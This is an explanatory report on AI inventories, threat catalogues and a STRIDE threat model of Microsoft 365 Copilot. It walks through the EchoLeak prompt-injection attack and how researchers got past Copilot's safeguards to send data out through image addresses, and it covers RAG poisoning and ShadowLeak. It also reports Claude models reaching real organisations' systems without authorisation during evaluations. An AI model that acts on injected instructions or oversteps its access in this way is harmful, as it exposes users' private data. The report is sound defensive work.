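The gaps in the list had mostly ordinary causes. After staff cuts in 2025, the team in charge of it suspended its quality reviews and accepted partial entries, because it considered a name and a contact better than nothing. The agency's policy didn't explicitly cover contractors' AI. The officials who managed the ID.me contract told the auditors they hadn't known that the company used AI. Criminal investigators found OMB's 2024 instructions unclear, and some worried about revealing their methods to colleagues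 outside law enforcement. Procurement officials had run some keyword searches but hadn't reviewed all of the agency's existing contracts for AI. The IRS already owned software that could search the contracts' full text, and had included it on the AI list.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first list only in March 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small business programmes, officials couldn't explain the earlier gaps because they lacked documentation and the responsible staff had changed. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general found that the new list omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Contract records from January show a $300,000 "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp" with the software company Palantir. It seems likely that this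 is the same pilot, in which case comparing the list with the contract records would have exposed the omission.

An agency may know about a system that its public list omits. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS had left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including facial recognition, but EconoTimes adds that all 66 were on the department's internal list. The IRS published 49 uses in December 2024 and had 107 on its internal list, and the rules allowed most of the omissions. Missing public entries are a failure of transparency, but it is worse for security when a system is missing from the internal list as well, as ID.me's was.

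### Why a list of uses can't support a threat model

The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which investigates complaints about imports, reports one of its AI uses in a single line. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists the use as "Prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails using AI", the product as M365 Copilot and the number of users as 1–100. The line satisfies OMB because sorting email is one of the 20 everyday uses, but writing a threat model would require at least six more facts.

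The first is the model and its version. Suppliers can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* describes how the State Department moved its chatbot from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the president told agencies to cancel Anthropic contracts. The chatbot was still called StateChat, but any security test of the old version no longer applied to the new one. An agency also can't obey such an order quickly unless it knows which of its tools run on Claude. Recording only the vendor's name may not be enough, because vendors build products on other companies' models.

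The commission's line doesn't list the product's software packages either, so nobody can check them against the CVE list. It also omits the data sources. Copilot might read only the incoming message, but if it also searches old email and shared files for context, a successful attack could expose far more.

Accounts and permissions are missing too. If the tool works through each employee's own account, an attacker who fools it can reach whatever that employee can reach, and the "1–100" users could be two clerks or the commission's leadership. An attacker could use a tool that only labels messages to hide an important email in the wrong folder, or one that forwards messages to send confidential evidence to a stranger.

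The last fact is whether the tool is exposed to the internet. Incoming email normally includes messages from outsiders, so there is probably a trust boundary between the sender and the tool. But a filter might stop some of those messages first, or the commission might use the tool only for internal mail. The entry doesn't include these details, so it isn't clear who could attempt prompt injection.

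Agencies give more detail about uses they report individually. DHS AI Explorer, a website that displays the department's data, has an entry for a language model that summarises tips from the public and suggests a category for each. The entry gives the vendor, the start date and the authorised IT system the tool belongs to. The model can recommend only categories from a fixed list, which limits what a malicious tip could achieve. This detail is useful to a threat modeller, but the entry includes it because somebody chose to describe the tool's output carefully. OMB's form has no field for package versions, accounts, permissions or exposure to the internet.

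These facts often belong in other files, since an authorised system has its own security documents. For example, the Department of the Treasury (2026) has published a privacy assessment of ChatGPT Enterprise that describes what information the system collects and how the department uses and shares it. Publishing less detail is also safer, because a full account of permissions would help attackers. An entry can reasonably leave these facts out if it directs readers to the right file, as the DHS entry does by naming the authorised system. The commission's entry gives no such reference. Private firms may have no such file, so the retailer should put the missing facts in its own internal inventory, including the connections that ETSI's standard requires.

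Even a detailed entry helps only if it is current. FedScoop reports that immigration officers had used a translation tool since June 2025, but the public list showed it as not yet deployed until a 2026 update.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials covers some of the missing facts, mainly those about the model, its data and its software packages. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a program. For the retailer's chatbot, a scanning tool would read the files where programmers declare the packages they use, then record each package's exact version and the other packages it depends on. An employee would have to add the model, because a rented model usually appears in the code only as a name in a setting.

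Two formats are widely used. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and has covered models and datasets since 2023. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and added sets of fields for AI and for datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. The table lists the main fields in both formats and fills them in for the commission's email tool, using the tool's public entry and inferences from it.

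| Fact | CycloneDX field | SPDX 3.0 field | Commission's email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | `name` | `name` | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Supplier | `supplier`, or `provider` for an online service | `suppliedBy` | Microsoft |
| Version | `version` | `packageVersion` | Unknown |
| Model | A component of type `machine-learning-model` | An `AIPackage` | Unknown; ask Microsoft |
| Digital fingerprint of the model file | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` | Unavailable, because Microsoft holds the file |
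| Training data | `datasets` | `trainedOn`, linked to a `DatasetPackage` | Unknown; ask Microsoft |
| Software packages | `components` and `dependencies` | `dependsOn` | Unknown; ask Microsoft |
| Known limits | `technicalLimitations` | `limitation` | May follow instructions hidden in an email |
| Data the service handles | `data` | No direct equivalent | Incoming email; other sources unknown |
| Whether use crosses a trust boundary | `x-trust-boundary` | No direct equivalent | Yes, if outsiders' email reaches it |

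Much of the last column is unknown. If the commission had built the system itself, a scanner could have filled in the packages within minutes. The gaps are still useful because they give the commission a list of questions for its supplier, Microsoft. Microsoft may decline to answer. It may also change the model a week after answering, so a bill of materials for an online service needs a date, and the customer needs a promise from the supplier to report changes.

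The US Commerce Department's 2021 list sets out the minimum contents of a component record for software in general: each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, plus the record's author and the time it was made. In August 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a draft update that added the component's digital fingerprint, its licence, the tool that produced the record and the stage at which the tool ran. None of these elements concerns training data, so a supplier could meet the whole list without telling customers where a model's data came from, which they need to know to judge the risk of data poisoning.

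A bill of materials also leaves out most of what an attacker could do after getting in. CycloneDX can record that a service requires a login, but neither format is designed to record that the chatbot's account can pay refunds of up to €50 without approval. The retailer has to record accounts, permissions and owners in the inventory itself and attach the bill of materials to the entry.

### Finding the systems nobody listed

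An inventory that relies on managers to report their AI will miss shadow AI, and surveys suggest there is a lot of it. In a 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, sponsored by the German software company Software AG, half the workers used AI tools that their employer hadn't provided, and 46% said they would refuse to give them up even if the employer banned them. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, for example by putting sensitive company information into free public tools.

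These similar figures measure different things. An employee at a firm with no AI policy can't break one, but can still use a tool the firm doesn't know about. Both sponsors also sell services to firms worried about this problem. The surveys are good evidence that shadow AI is common, but the retailer can't use them to estimate how much it has, so it has to search.

Sign-in records are a good place to start. When an employee signs up for an AI tool with a work account, the company's login system usually records the tool's name and what the employee has allowed it to read. An entry might show that a note-taking app can read every meeting in someone's calendar, a permission that a threat model needs to include. The records don't cover tools that people sign up for with a private email address or that need no account.

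The security team can find some of those in network logs by comparing the internet addresses that office computers contact with a list of AI providers' addresses. This would probably reveal the employee who pastes customers' complaints into a free online tool, if the employee uses a company computer or network. It misses private phones and home computers. It also misses AI inside products the company already uses, because the traffic goes to the same address as before and the supplier contacts the AI provider from its own servers.

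Expense claims and contracts reveal tools that somebody paid for, but they miss free tools and AI features that a supplier adds to an existing product at no extra charge. IRS procurement officials told GAO that contracts often describe a desired result without mentioning AI, although an official who had tested keyword searches thought they would work. The auditors suggested that the procurement and AI teams choose the search terms together and examine the most likely matches. A firm could also ask each supplier whether it uses AI, which might have exposed the ID.me omission much sooner.

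To find AI systems that a company's own programmers have built, a scanner searches the company's stored code for AI packages, providers' addresses and the secret keys that give a program access to a model. It may find an abandoned experiment that still contains a working key. It can't find bought products or scripts that people keep on their own laptops.

A staff survey can uncover AI use on private phones, which no log covers. It can also reveal why people chose a tool, which helps if the company wants to offer an approved replacement. However, employees may not admit to something that could get them disciplined, so a promise not to punish anyone should help. Asking about tasks, such as how people summarise long documents, should also help, because many don't realise that a familiar product now contains AI.

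A company can use two of these methods to estimate roughly how many AI tools it has yet to find, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the retailer finds 20 AI tools in its sign-in records and 15 through a survey, with 10 in both. The survey found half of the tools in the sign-in records. If it also found half of all the tools, the total is 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30. The two methods together found 25, so about five remain. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the methods miss tools independently, and an employee who signs up with a private address to avoid notice is also likely to leave the tool out of a survey.

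## Catalogues of known threats: MITRE ATLAS compared with recorded incidents

Once an organisation has an inventory, it has to work out how someone could attack each system. Few retailers employ anyone who has attacked an AI system, so their staff would struggle to think of every method. Public catalogues collect the methods that researchers and criminals have already used. One of the most detailed for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, which also maintains the CVE list of software vulnerabilities. An ATLAS entry describes a method that could work against many different systems, whereas a CVE entry describes a flaw in particular products.

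### How ATLAS works

MITRE and Microsoft started ATLAS in 2020. They copied the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, so that security staff who knew ATT&CK could read ATLAS. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, explains the parts. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, and some techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques. A case study describes an attack on an AI system and lists the techniques in the order the attacker used them. ATLAS also lists mitigations and the techniques each one counters.

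Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder often has to break into an ordinary network before reaching the AI system. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the levels of access an attacker can have to a model, from asking a public chatbot questions to holding a copy of the model file. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack, such as by training a copy of the model to practise on.

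Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, used both tactics in a 2020 exercise. The target was a model that automatically approved requests for cloud computing resources. The team sent it enough queries to build a working copy, then searched the copy for inputs it misjudged. Those inputs made the real model approve requests it should have refused. The team never touched the model's code, so reviewing the code for flaws would probably not have prevented the attack.

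MITRE admits a technique only if published research or a documented incident supports it. This rule keeps out speculation, but a technique can qualify without ever having harmed anyone. Since September 2025, the catalogue's data has also given each technique a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. Many of the case studies are also exercises, like Microsoft's, so the total number of case studies isn't a count of real attacks.

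The main parts of the entry for prompt injection are these:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection |
| Tactic | Execution: getting a system to run the attacker's commands |
| Description | An attacker writes input that makes a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions |
| Sub-techniques | Direct (the attacker types the instruction), indirect (the model reads it in another source), triggered (a user's action or a system event sets it off) |
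| Mitigations include | Filters on what enters and leaves the model, written rules for the model, further training |
| Case studies include | A maths website whose model ran a visitor's commands and exposed a secret key; a web page with hidden text that made Bing's chatbot ask users for personal details |

With the identifier, the retailer, its model supplier and an outside tester can use the same name for an attack in their reports. The retailer can use the sub-techniques as a reminder to consider text that the chatbot reads from other sources as well as messages from customers. The mitigations are less helpful because they are general. Only somebody who has looked at the retailer's refund account would know that it pays without checking for an order.

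ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. CyberDefenders, a training company, counts about 101 techniques (170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies in release 2026.05, from late May 2026. EC-Council, another training company, counts 35 mitigations. Much of the growth concerns agents, AI systems that take actions with little supervision. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that a single update, made with the security company Zenity, added 14 techniques for agents.

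A threat model finished in September 2025 would therefore have been missing about 58 entries by the following May. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so the current total is probably higher. The retailer should write the release number on its threat model and check what is new at each review.

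### The OWASP lists and NIST's taxonomy

OWASP, the non-profit behind the CycloneDX format, publishes two top-ten lists for people who design and build AI applications. The 2025 list for applications based on language models starts with prompt injection. It also includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The list for agents, from December 2025, starts with agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes the agent's objective. Each entry has examples and preventive measures. A programmer can read either list in an afternoon, but the limit of ten is arbitrary and excludes lower-ranked weaknesses.

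NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), by Vassilev and colleagues, is a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In the 2025 edition, the three main classes for generative AI are supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy is mainly meant to give standards writers a common set of terms, and it is less convenient than ATLAS for planning a test.

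On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition under a new number, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes a separate index of these attacks. A contract that uses NIST's terms should therefore name the edition.

The catalogues overlap, but the same threat appears in different places in each. Suppose the retailer's chatbot searches an index of help pages and customer reviews before it answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it gives the model facts that weren't in its training data. An attacker posts a review stating that the shop refunds headphones without proof of purchase. If the search finds that review when a customer asks about headphones, the chatbot may repeat the false policy or act on it.

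| Catalogue | Where the poisoned review belongs |
|---|---|
| ATLAS | RAG Poisoning, under the tactic Persistence; also indirect prompt injection if the review contains instructions |
| OWASP list for language model applications | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers search indexes; also Data and Model Poisoning, and Prompt Injection |
| OWASP list for agents | Memory and Context Poisoning; also Agent Goal Hijack if the review changes what the agent tries to do |
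| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, as an attack on integrity |

ATLAS lists the attack under Persistence because the review stays in the index and can affect many later conversations. NIST classifies it by how the text reaches the model. Each choice is reasonable, but a retailer that asks its supplier about "data poisoning" may get an answer about training data alone. The poisoned review requires no access to the training data, so renting a model from a careful supplier doesn't prevent it. Describing the attack in a sentence and then adding the identifiers is safer. Anyone counting covered entries could also count protection against this one review three times in a single OWASP list.

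### Threats that ATLAS may be missing

A team that works through every entry in ATLAS could still miss threats that ATLAS doesn't list. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) looks for such gaps. It collects 93 threats: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about AI failures) and 55 from research papers. It also examines 854 machine learning code repositories, using GitHub and a list of Python security warnings. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract attack methods, weaknesses and the stage of development each attack targeted from more than 300 articles.

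Reported threats beyond ATLAS's coverage include the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and the leakage of data that a model has memorised. In a third threat, an attacker defeats a model's safety rules by having it compare candidate inputs, keeping the better one, changing it slightly and repeating the process.

Of the 93 threats, 67 came from sources other than ATLAS, but some of these may already be in ATLAS because a research paper can describe a method that already has an entry. ATLAS had entries for copying a model through its interface and for leaks from language models well before December 2025, and Microsoft's exercise in 2020 involved copying a model. The threats from other sources in those two categories are probably new versions of listed techniques. The attack that uses the model's comparisons is more likely to be missing from ATLAS, though it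 could also fit under the broader technique of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules.

The threat count may also be too high. Foundjem and colleagues had GPT-4o base its answers on passages from the articles, which reduces invention, but a language model can still treat two descriptions of one attack as two threats. The paper also wrongly lists GPT-2, a language model, among convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly for images. That mistake doesn't affect the count, but it suggests that nobody checked all the labels carefully. ATLAS has added dozens of entries since the study, so some of the gaps may have closed.

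The code repositories produced a more useful result. The most frequent weaknesses there were ordinary: denial of service (making a program unavailable), poor checking of input, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. The software with the worst weaknesses included OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and the text editor Vim. ATLAS isn't meant to list flaws in individual programs, so a firm that used it alone could write a thorough account of attacks on its model and still run an old version of OpenSSL that intruders could exploit.

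### What goes wrong in recorded incidents

Another way to test a catalogue is to start with recorded incidents. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 reports from the AI Incident Database, dated between 30 May and 17 November 2025, into nine categories of its own.

| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
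| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six categories together | 9 | 7% |

The other six include poisoning, privacy, bias and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler concludes that researchers concentrate on novel attacks while misuse and unreliable outputs cause most of the problems in practice. He also criticises ATLAS for leaving out most failures that involve no attacker.

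These figures should be read with caution. The methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, which contradicts the results. Huwyler reports that all 133 incidents fitted his nine categories, but categories this broad could cover almost any incident. Misuse, for example, includes deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people) and disinformation, but also prompt injection and shadow AI. Some of the 81 cases could therefore be attacks that ATLAS covers, but the published totals don't separate them.

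The database is a skewed sample because it depends on somebody noticing a failure and making it public. A faked video of a politician is public from the start, but a company that discovers a poisoned dataset may tell nobody, and a company whose model someone has copied may never find out. Huwyler thinks companies often keep bias and gradual loss of accuracy to themselves. The same problem applies at least as strongly to theft and poisoning, so the low counts for attacks are weak evidence that attacks are rare.

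The 36 unreliable outputs are harder to dismiss, because they show that a system can cause a public failure without an attacker. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot, which nobody had attacked, gave him wrong information about refunds. The retailer could easily face the same kind of claim, and would probably not have considered that risk if it took its threats only from ATLAS. OWASP's list for language model applications covers it under Misinformation.

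Neither study can measure what share of all threats ATLAS covers, because nobody has a complete list. Together they give the retailer good reason to look beyond the catalogue for ordinary software flaws and for mistakes that involve no attacker.

### Whether a record of past attacks is enough

MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so Huwyler's description of ATLAS and the OWASP lists as "static catalogs" fits ATLAS less well than it did. MITRE also investigates some incidents soon after people report them. Its *OpenClaw Investigation* studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous supervision, and matched them to techniques and mitigations. But under the rule on evidence, an attack still gets an entry only after somebody has tried it, so the first victims of a new method can't look it up in ATLAS.

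How useful a record of past attacks is depends on how often attackers need new methods. CISA's warning *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) describes intruders who use AI agents to automate their attacks. By November, CISA had responded to numerous such incidents in the United States. It found that the agents made intrusions faster and more numerous, but didn't change the techniques attackers used or the vulnerabilities they exploited. If so, a record of past attacks remains a good guide, but a firm has less time to act on it.

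That evidence comes mostly from break-ins to conventional networks, where attackers have had decades to find out what works. Attacks on AI systems are newer and still changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the October additions to ATT&CK. A team modelling threats to an agent can expect its catalogue to be less complete than one for an office network.

Catalogues offer some guidance on controls, though critics also complain that they prescribe none. ATLAS lists 35 mitigations, OWASP suggests preventive measures for every entry, and NIST's taxonomy discusses defences and their limits. But firms still have to decide which measures they need and estimate what an attack would cost. Huwyler gives the example of an engineer who can identify a membership inference attack in ATLAS but gets no help in turning it into a likely financial loss. A catalogue can't supply that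 figure because it depends on the firm. An attack that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data might be harmless for a model trained on product descriptions and very expensive for one trained on patients' files.

Defenders of the catalogues reply that a shared list makes teams more thorough. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports from its own work that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. CyberDefenders recommends going through each tactic and asking what an attacker could do with the access a system allows, so that teams have a starting point. Neither company gives data, and both earn money from helping firms do this work. But the argument is plausible, because people forget things, and a programmer who has never heard of RAG poisoning is unlikely to think of it.

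A list can also lead to the box-ticking it is meant to prevent. The retailer could write "not applicable" beside 160 of the 170 entries in an hour. As with a standard's controls, it would do better to trace the chatbot's data and permissions first, then use the list to look for threats it missed. Every "not applicable" should have a reason that another person can check. For example, "The chatbot reads no outside documents" is a good reason, but it stops being valid if someone adds customer reviews to the chatbot's index.

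Some entries can also become tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts, which MITRE plans to publish, that imitate prompt injection attacks on an organisation's chatbot. The retailer would learn much more from a result such as "the chatbot approved three of 50 false refunds" than from a tick beside AML.T0051.

### When the AI system is the source of the harm

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy both describe attackers and their methods, but in 2026 several AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers these cases and a fourth. The models were working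 on hacking exercises whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 test transcripts initially missed the fourth case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

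*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has since named this kind of event a "control incident". It defines this as an incident in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The agencies call an event a control incident when the AI is its source, and a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or its data is the target. Harm from prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction. Anthropic's cases are less clear, since the operator had told the models to hack something, but they probably still fit the definition because the exercise was supposed to stay inside a simulation.

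ATLAS has no natural place for such an event. Its techniques could describe each step the model took, but the catalogue is designed for steps chosen by an adversary. NIST's taxonomy has the same limit, because it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge. OWASP's lists fit better. The list for agents includes Rogue Agents, an entry for agents that depart from their intended purpose. The list for language model applications includes Excessive Agency, which applies regardless of why the model went wrong, because the weakness is in the permissions.

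The retailer's chatbot is far less capable of breaking into anything than the models in these tests, but its threat model should still include a row with no attacker, covering what the chatbot could do with its existing accounts if it misunderstood its task. As with prompt injection, it could pay refunds that nobody is owed. Requiring an employee's approval for anything above €50 limits the loss in both cases.

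## A threat model for one system: Microsoft 365 Copilot and the EchoLeak flaw

A catalogue such as ATLAS lists attacks that have worked somewhere. To find out which could work on a particular system, a firm has to write down how that system works and look for places where an attacker could interfere. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful example because many organisations run it and researchers have published a detailed account of an attack on it. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and it uses employees' own emails and files to answer their questions and draft text. EchoLeak, a flaw made public in June 2025, let an outsider steal some of that material by sending an email.

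Suppose the retailer gives Copilot to its head office staff. The threat model will be quite different from the one for its refund chatbot, which strangers can use but which can reach only the orders and the refund account. Only employees can use Copilot, but it can read almost everything they can.

### Assets and data flows

The first step is to list the assets worth protecting. According to Microsoft, Copilot draws on emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and anything an employee attaches to a request. For the retailer's finance director, that could include the payroll, supplier contracts and unannounced sales results. The accuracy of Copilot's answers is also an asset, because somebody may pay an invoice based on one. Copilot stores past conversations, and these belong on the list too. The language model belongs on Microsoft's list of assets, since the retailer only rents the use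 of it.

Microsoft states that Copilot can reach only data the signed-in employee is allowed to open. How much this limits the damage from any one attack depends on how sensible the retailer's file permissions are. If someone once shared the payroll folder with the whole company, Copilot can read it for every employee, and will find it much faster than an employee would by browsing.

The next job is to follow the data. An ordinary use of Copilot might go like this:

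1. A supplier emails a price list to the finance director.
2. A week later, she asks Copilot what the retailer will pay for headphones next year.
3. Copilot searches the data she can open, using Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's programs to a company's data. It finds the price list and an internal budget.
4. Copilot adds passages from both to her question and sends the combined text, the prompt, to the language model.
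5. The model writes an answer, and Copilot returns it to the program she is using.
6. The program displays the answer and fetches any images in it from the internet.

Microsoft's description of the architecture covers steps 2 to 5. It omits the arrival of the email and the display of the answer, perhaps because neither is strictly part of Copilot, but EchoLeak depended on both. The threat model should therefore trace each piece of text back to its author and follow the answer until no program processes it further.

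### Trust boundaries and attackers

These steps cross three trust boundaries. The first is between the employee and Copilot at step 2, where the company's login system checks who is asking. The second is at step 4, where an outsider's text joins the employee's question and the company's private documents in a single prompt. The third comes after step 5, when the program on the director's computer receives the answer. The program trusts the answer because it comes from Copilot, but an outsider's email may have shaped it, and the program can contact the internet.

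The boundary at step 4 is easy to overlook because the email is already inside the company. It has passed the spam filter and may have been in the mailbox for months. But a stranger wrote it, and the language model cannot reliably distinguish the stranger's instructions from the director's.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have precise terms for what such a stranger can do. The sender controls every word of the email, but the email is only one part of the prompt. The sender can therefore *contribute* to the prompt but cannot read or change the rest of it. By contributing, the sender can *influence* the answer. Each power is weaker than the one before, and the person writing the threat model has to judge whether influence over the answer is enough to do harm.

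The retailer should consider at least four kinds of attacker. An outsider with an email account needs the fewest resources. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that this attacker can't log in to Copilot and has no accomplice in the company, but can get an ordinary-looking email delivered. A curious or dishonest employee can ask Copilot questions directly, as can a thief with an employee's password. An intruder inside Microsoft could do more harm than any of them, but the retailer can do little about this risk except limit the data it stores with Microsoft.

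### The six STRIDE questions

STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999 for ordinary software. The name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. Asking about all six at each boundary gives 18 cells, which the retailer might fill in like this:

| Question | Employee's request enters Copilot | Outsider's email enters the prompt | Answer enters the employee's program |
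|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoofing:** can someone pose as another person? | A thief with the director's password asks the questions | A sender poses as a supplier, and Copilot repeats false bank details | The answer links to a fake login page |
| **Tampering:** can someone alter data or commands? | Someone changes the request before Copilot receives it | An email changes what Copilot does with the request | The answer contains a false figure that an outsider planted |
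| **Repudiation:** can someone deny what they did? | An employee denies asking about a colleague's pay | Nobody can tell which email shaped the answer | Nobody can tell what the program sent out |
| **Information disclosure:** can someone see what they shouldn't? | An employee finds a file that a colleague shared too widely | Private files join an outsider's instructions in one prompt | The program sends private data to an outsider's server |
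| **Denial of service:** can someone make the system unusable? | Automated requests use up the company's allowance | A flood of emails crowds useful documents out of the answers | A malformed answer freezes the program |
| **Elevation of privilege:** can someone gain powers they weren't given? | Copilot opens a file that the employee can't | A sender with no access steers an assistant that has the director's access | An outsider's text makes the program act under the director's login |

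The retailer can deal with denial of service last, because if Copilot stopped working for a day, head office would be annoyed but the shops would stay open. The worst cell is probably elevation of privilege in the email column, since anyone can send the email and a successful attacker could get everything the director can read.

STRIDE doesn't cover harm that happens without an attacker, so the retailer needs an extra line under the table for mistakes, such as Copilot misreading a genuine price list.

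### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that looked like ordinary business text. The employee didn't have to open it. The next time the employee asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive data and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program then requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker. Researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click", although the employee does have to use Copilot.

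*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the Aim team got past four of Microsoft's safeguards. The table below sets each stage against the retailer's threat model.

| Stage | Safeguard that failed | Matching row and column | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot accepts an email containing instructions | A filter that looks for prompt injection | Tampering, email | Yes |
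| The email and private files meet in one prompt | None | Information disclosure, email | Yes |
| The model selects sensitive data for the sender | None | Elevation of privilege, email | Yes |
| The answer carries the data in an image's address | Removal of links to outside websites | Information disclosure, answer | The leak, but not the route |
| The program requests the image through a service it trusts | A list of addresses the program may contact | None | No |
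| The answer doesn't mention the email | References to the sources used | Repudiation, email | Yes |

The stage missing from the table was the hardest to find. The list of approved addresses should have stopped the program from contacting the attacker's server, but the researchers searched the services on the list until they found one that would pass the request on. A retailer couldn't reasonably have predicted this route, because it would have needed to know how dozens of Microsoft's services behave.

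The director has enough reason to restrict what Copilot can read once she knows that an outsider's email can steer it and that data might leave with the answer. She doesn't need to know exactly how the data would get out. That matters mainly to Microsoft, which has to block the route.

A team could have anticipated EchoLeak before June 2025, because the general pattern had been public well before then. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the conditions for these attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. A team that checked Copilot for those conditions would have found the main danger with three questions instead of 18. The three questions are a quick first check, but they cover only data theft. They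 wouldn't have led the team to the false bank details in the spoofing row, which can cost a retailer money without any data leaving the company.

### Severity, fix and known exploitation

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability database lists two CVSS scores for it, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

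Microsoft and NVD agree that the attack is easy, needs no account and exposes a great deal of data. Microsoft counts slight damage to integrity, while NVD counts none. Microsoft also says that the flaw affects things beyond the faulty component, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and NVD disagrees. The disagreement over scope affects the score more. If NVD changed only that answer, the damage term in the version 3.1 formula would be 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) = 3.99, leaving out a further term too small to matter. The term for ease of attack would stay at 3.89. The formula multiplies the sum of the two by 1.08 when scope changes, which gives 8.51, and CVSS rounds that up to 8.6. Much of the gap between "high" and "critical" therefore comes from this disagreement over scope. The retailer's table counts a change of scope, as Microsoft does, because the harm falls on emails and files outside Copilot.

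Nobody has reported a theft that used EchoLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and CISA's entry in the same record, dated 14 June 2025, lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, and it did work on a commercial product, but only researchers are known to have run it.

Customers have to take much of this on trust. The request for the image went to an approved Microsoft service, so a customer's network log would probably have shown nothing unusual. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on another product that was even harder to see. A hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an attacker. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the theft might have left no trace on the victim's computer or network. OpenAI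 fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the paper found no sign of a campaign against real victims. In both cases, the supplier holds most of the evidence about whether anyone used the flaw.

### What the customer can do

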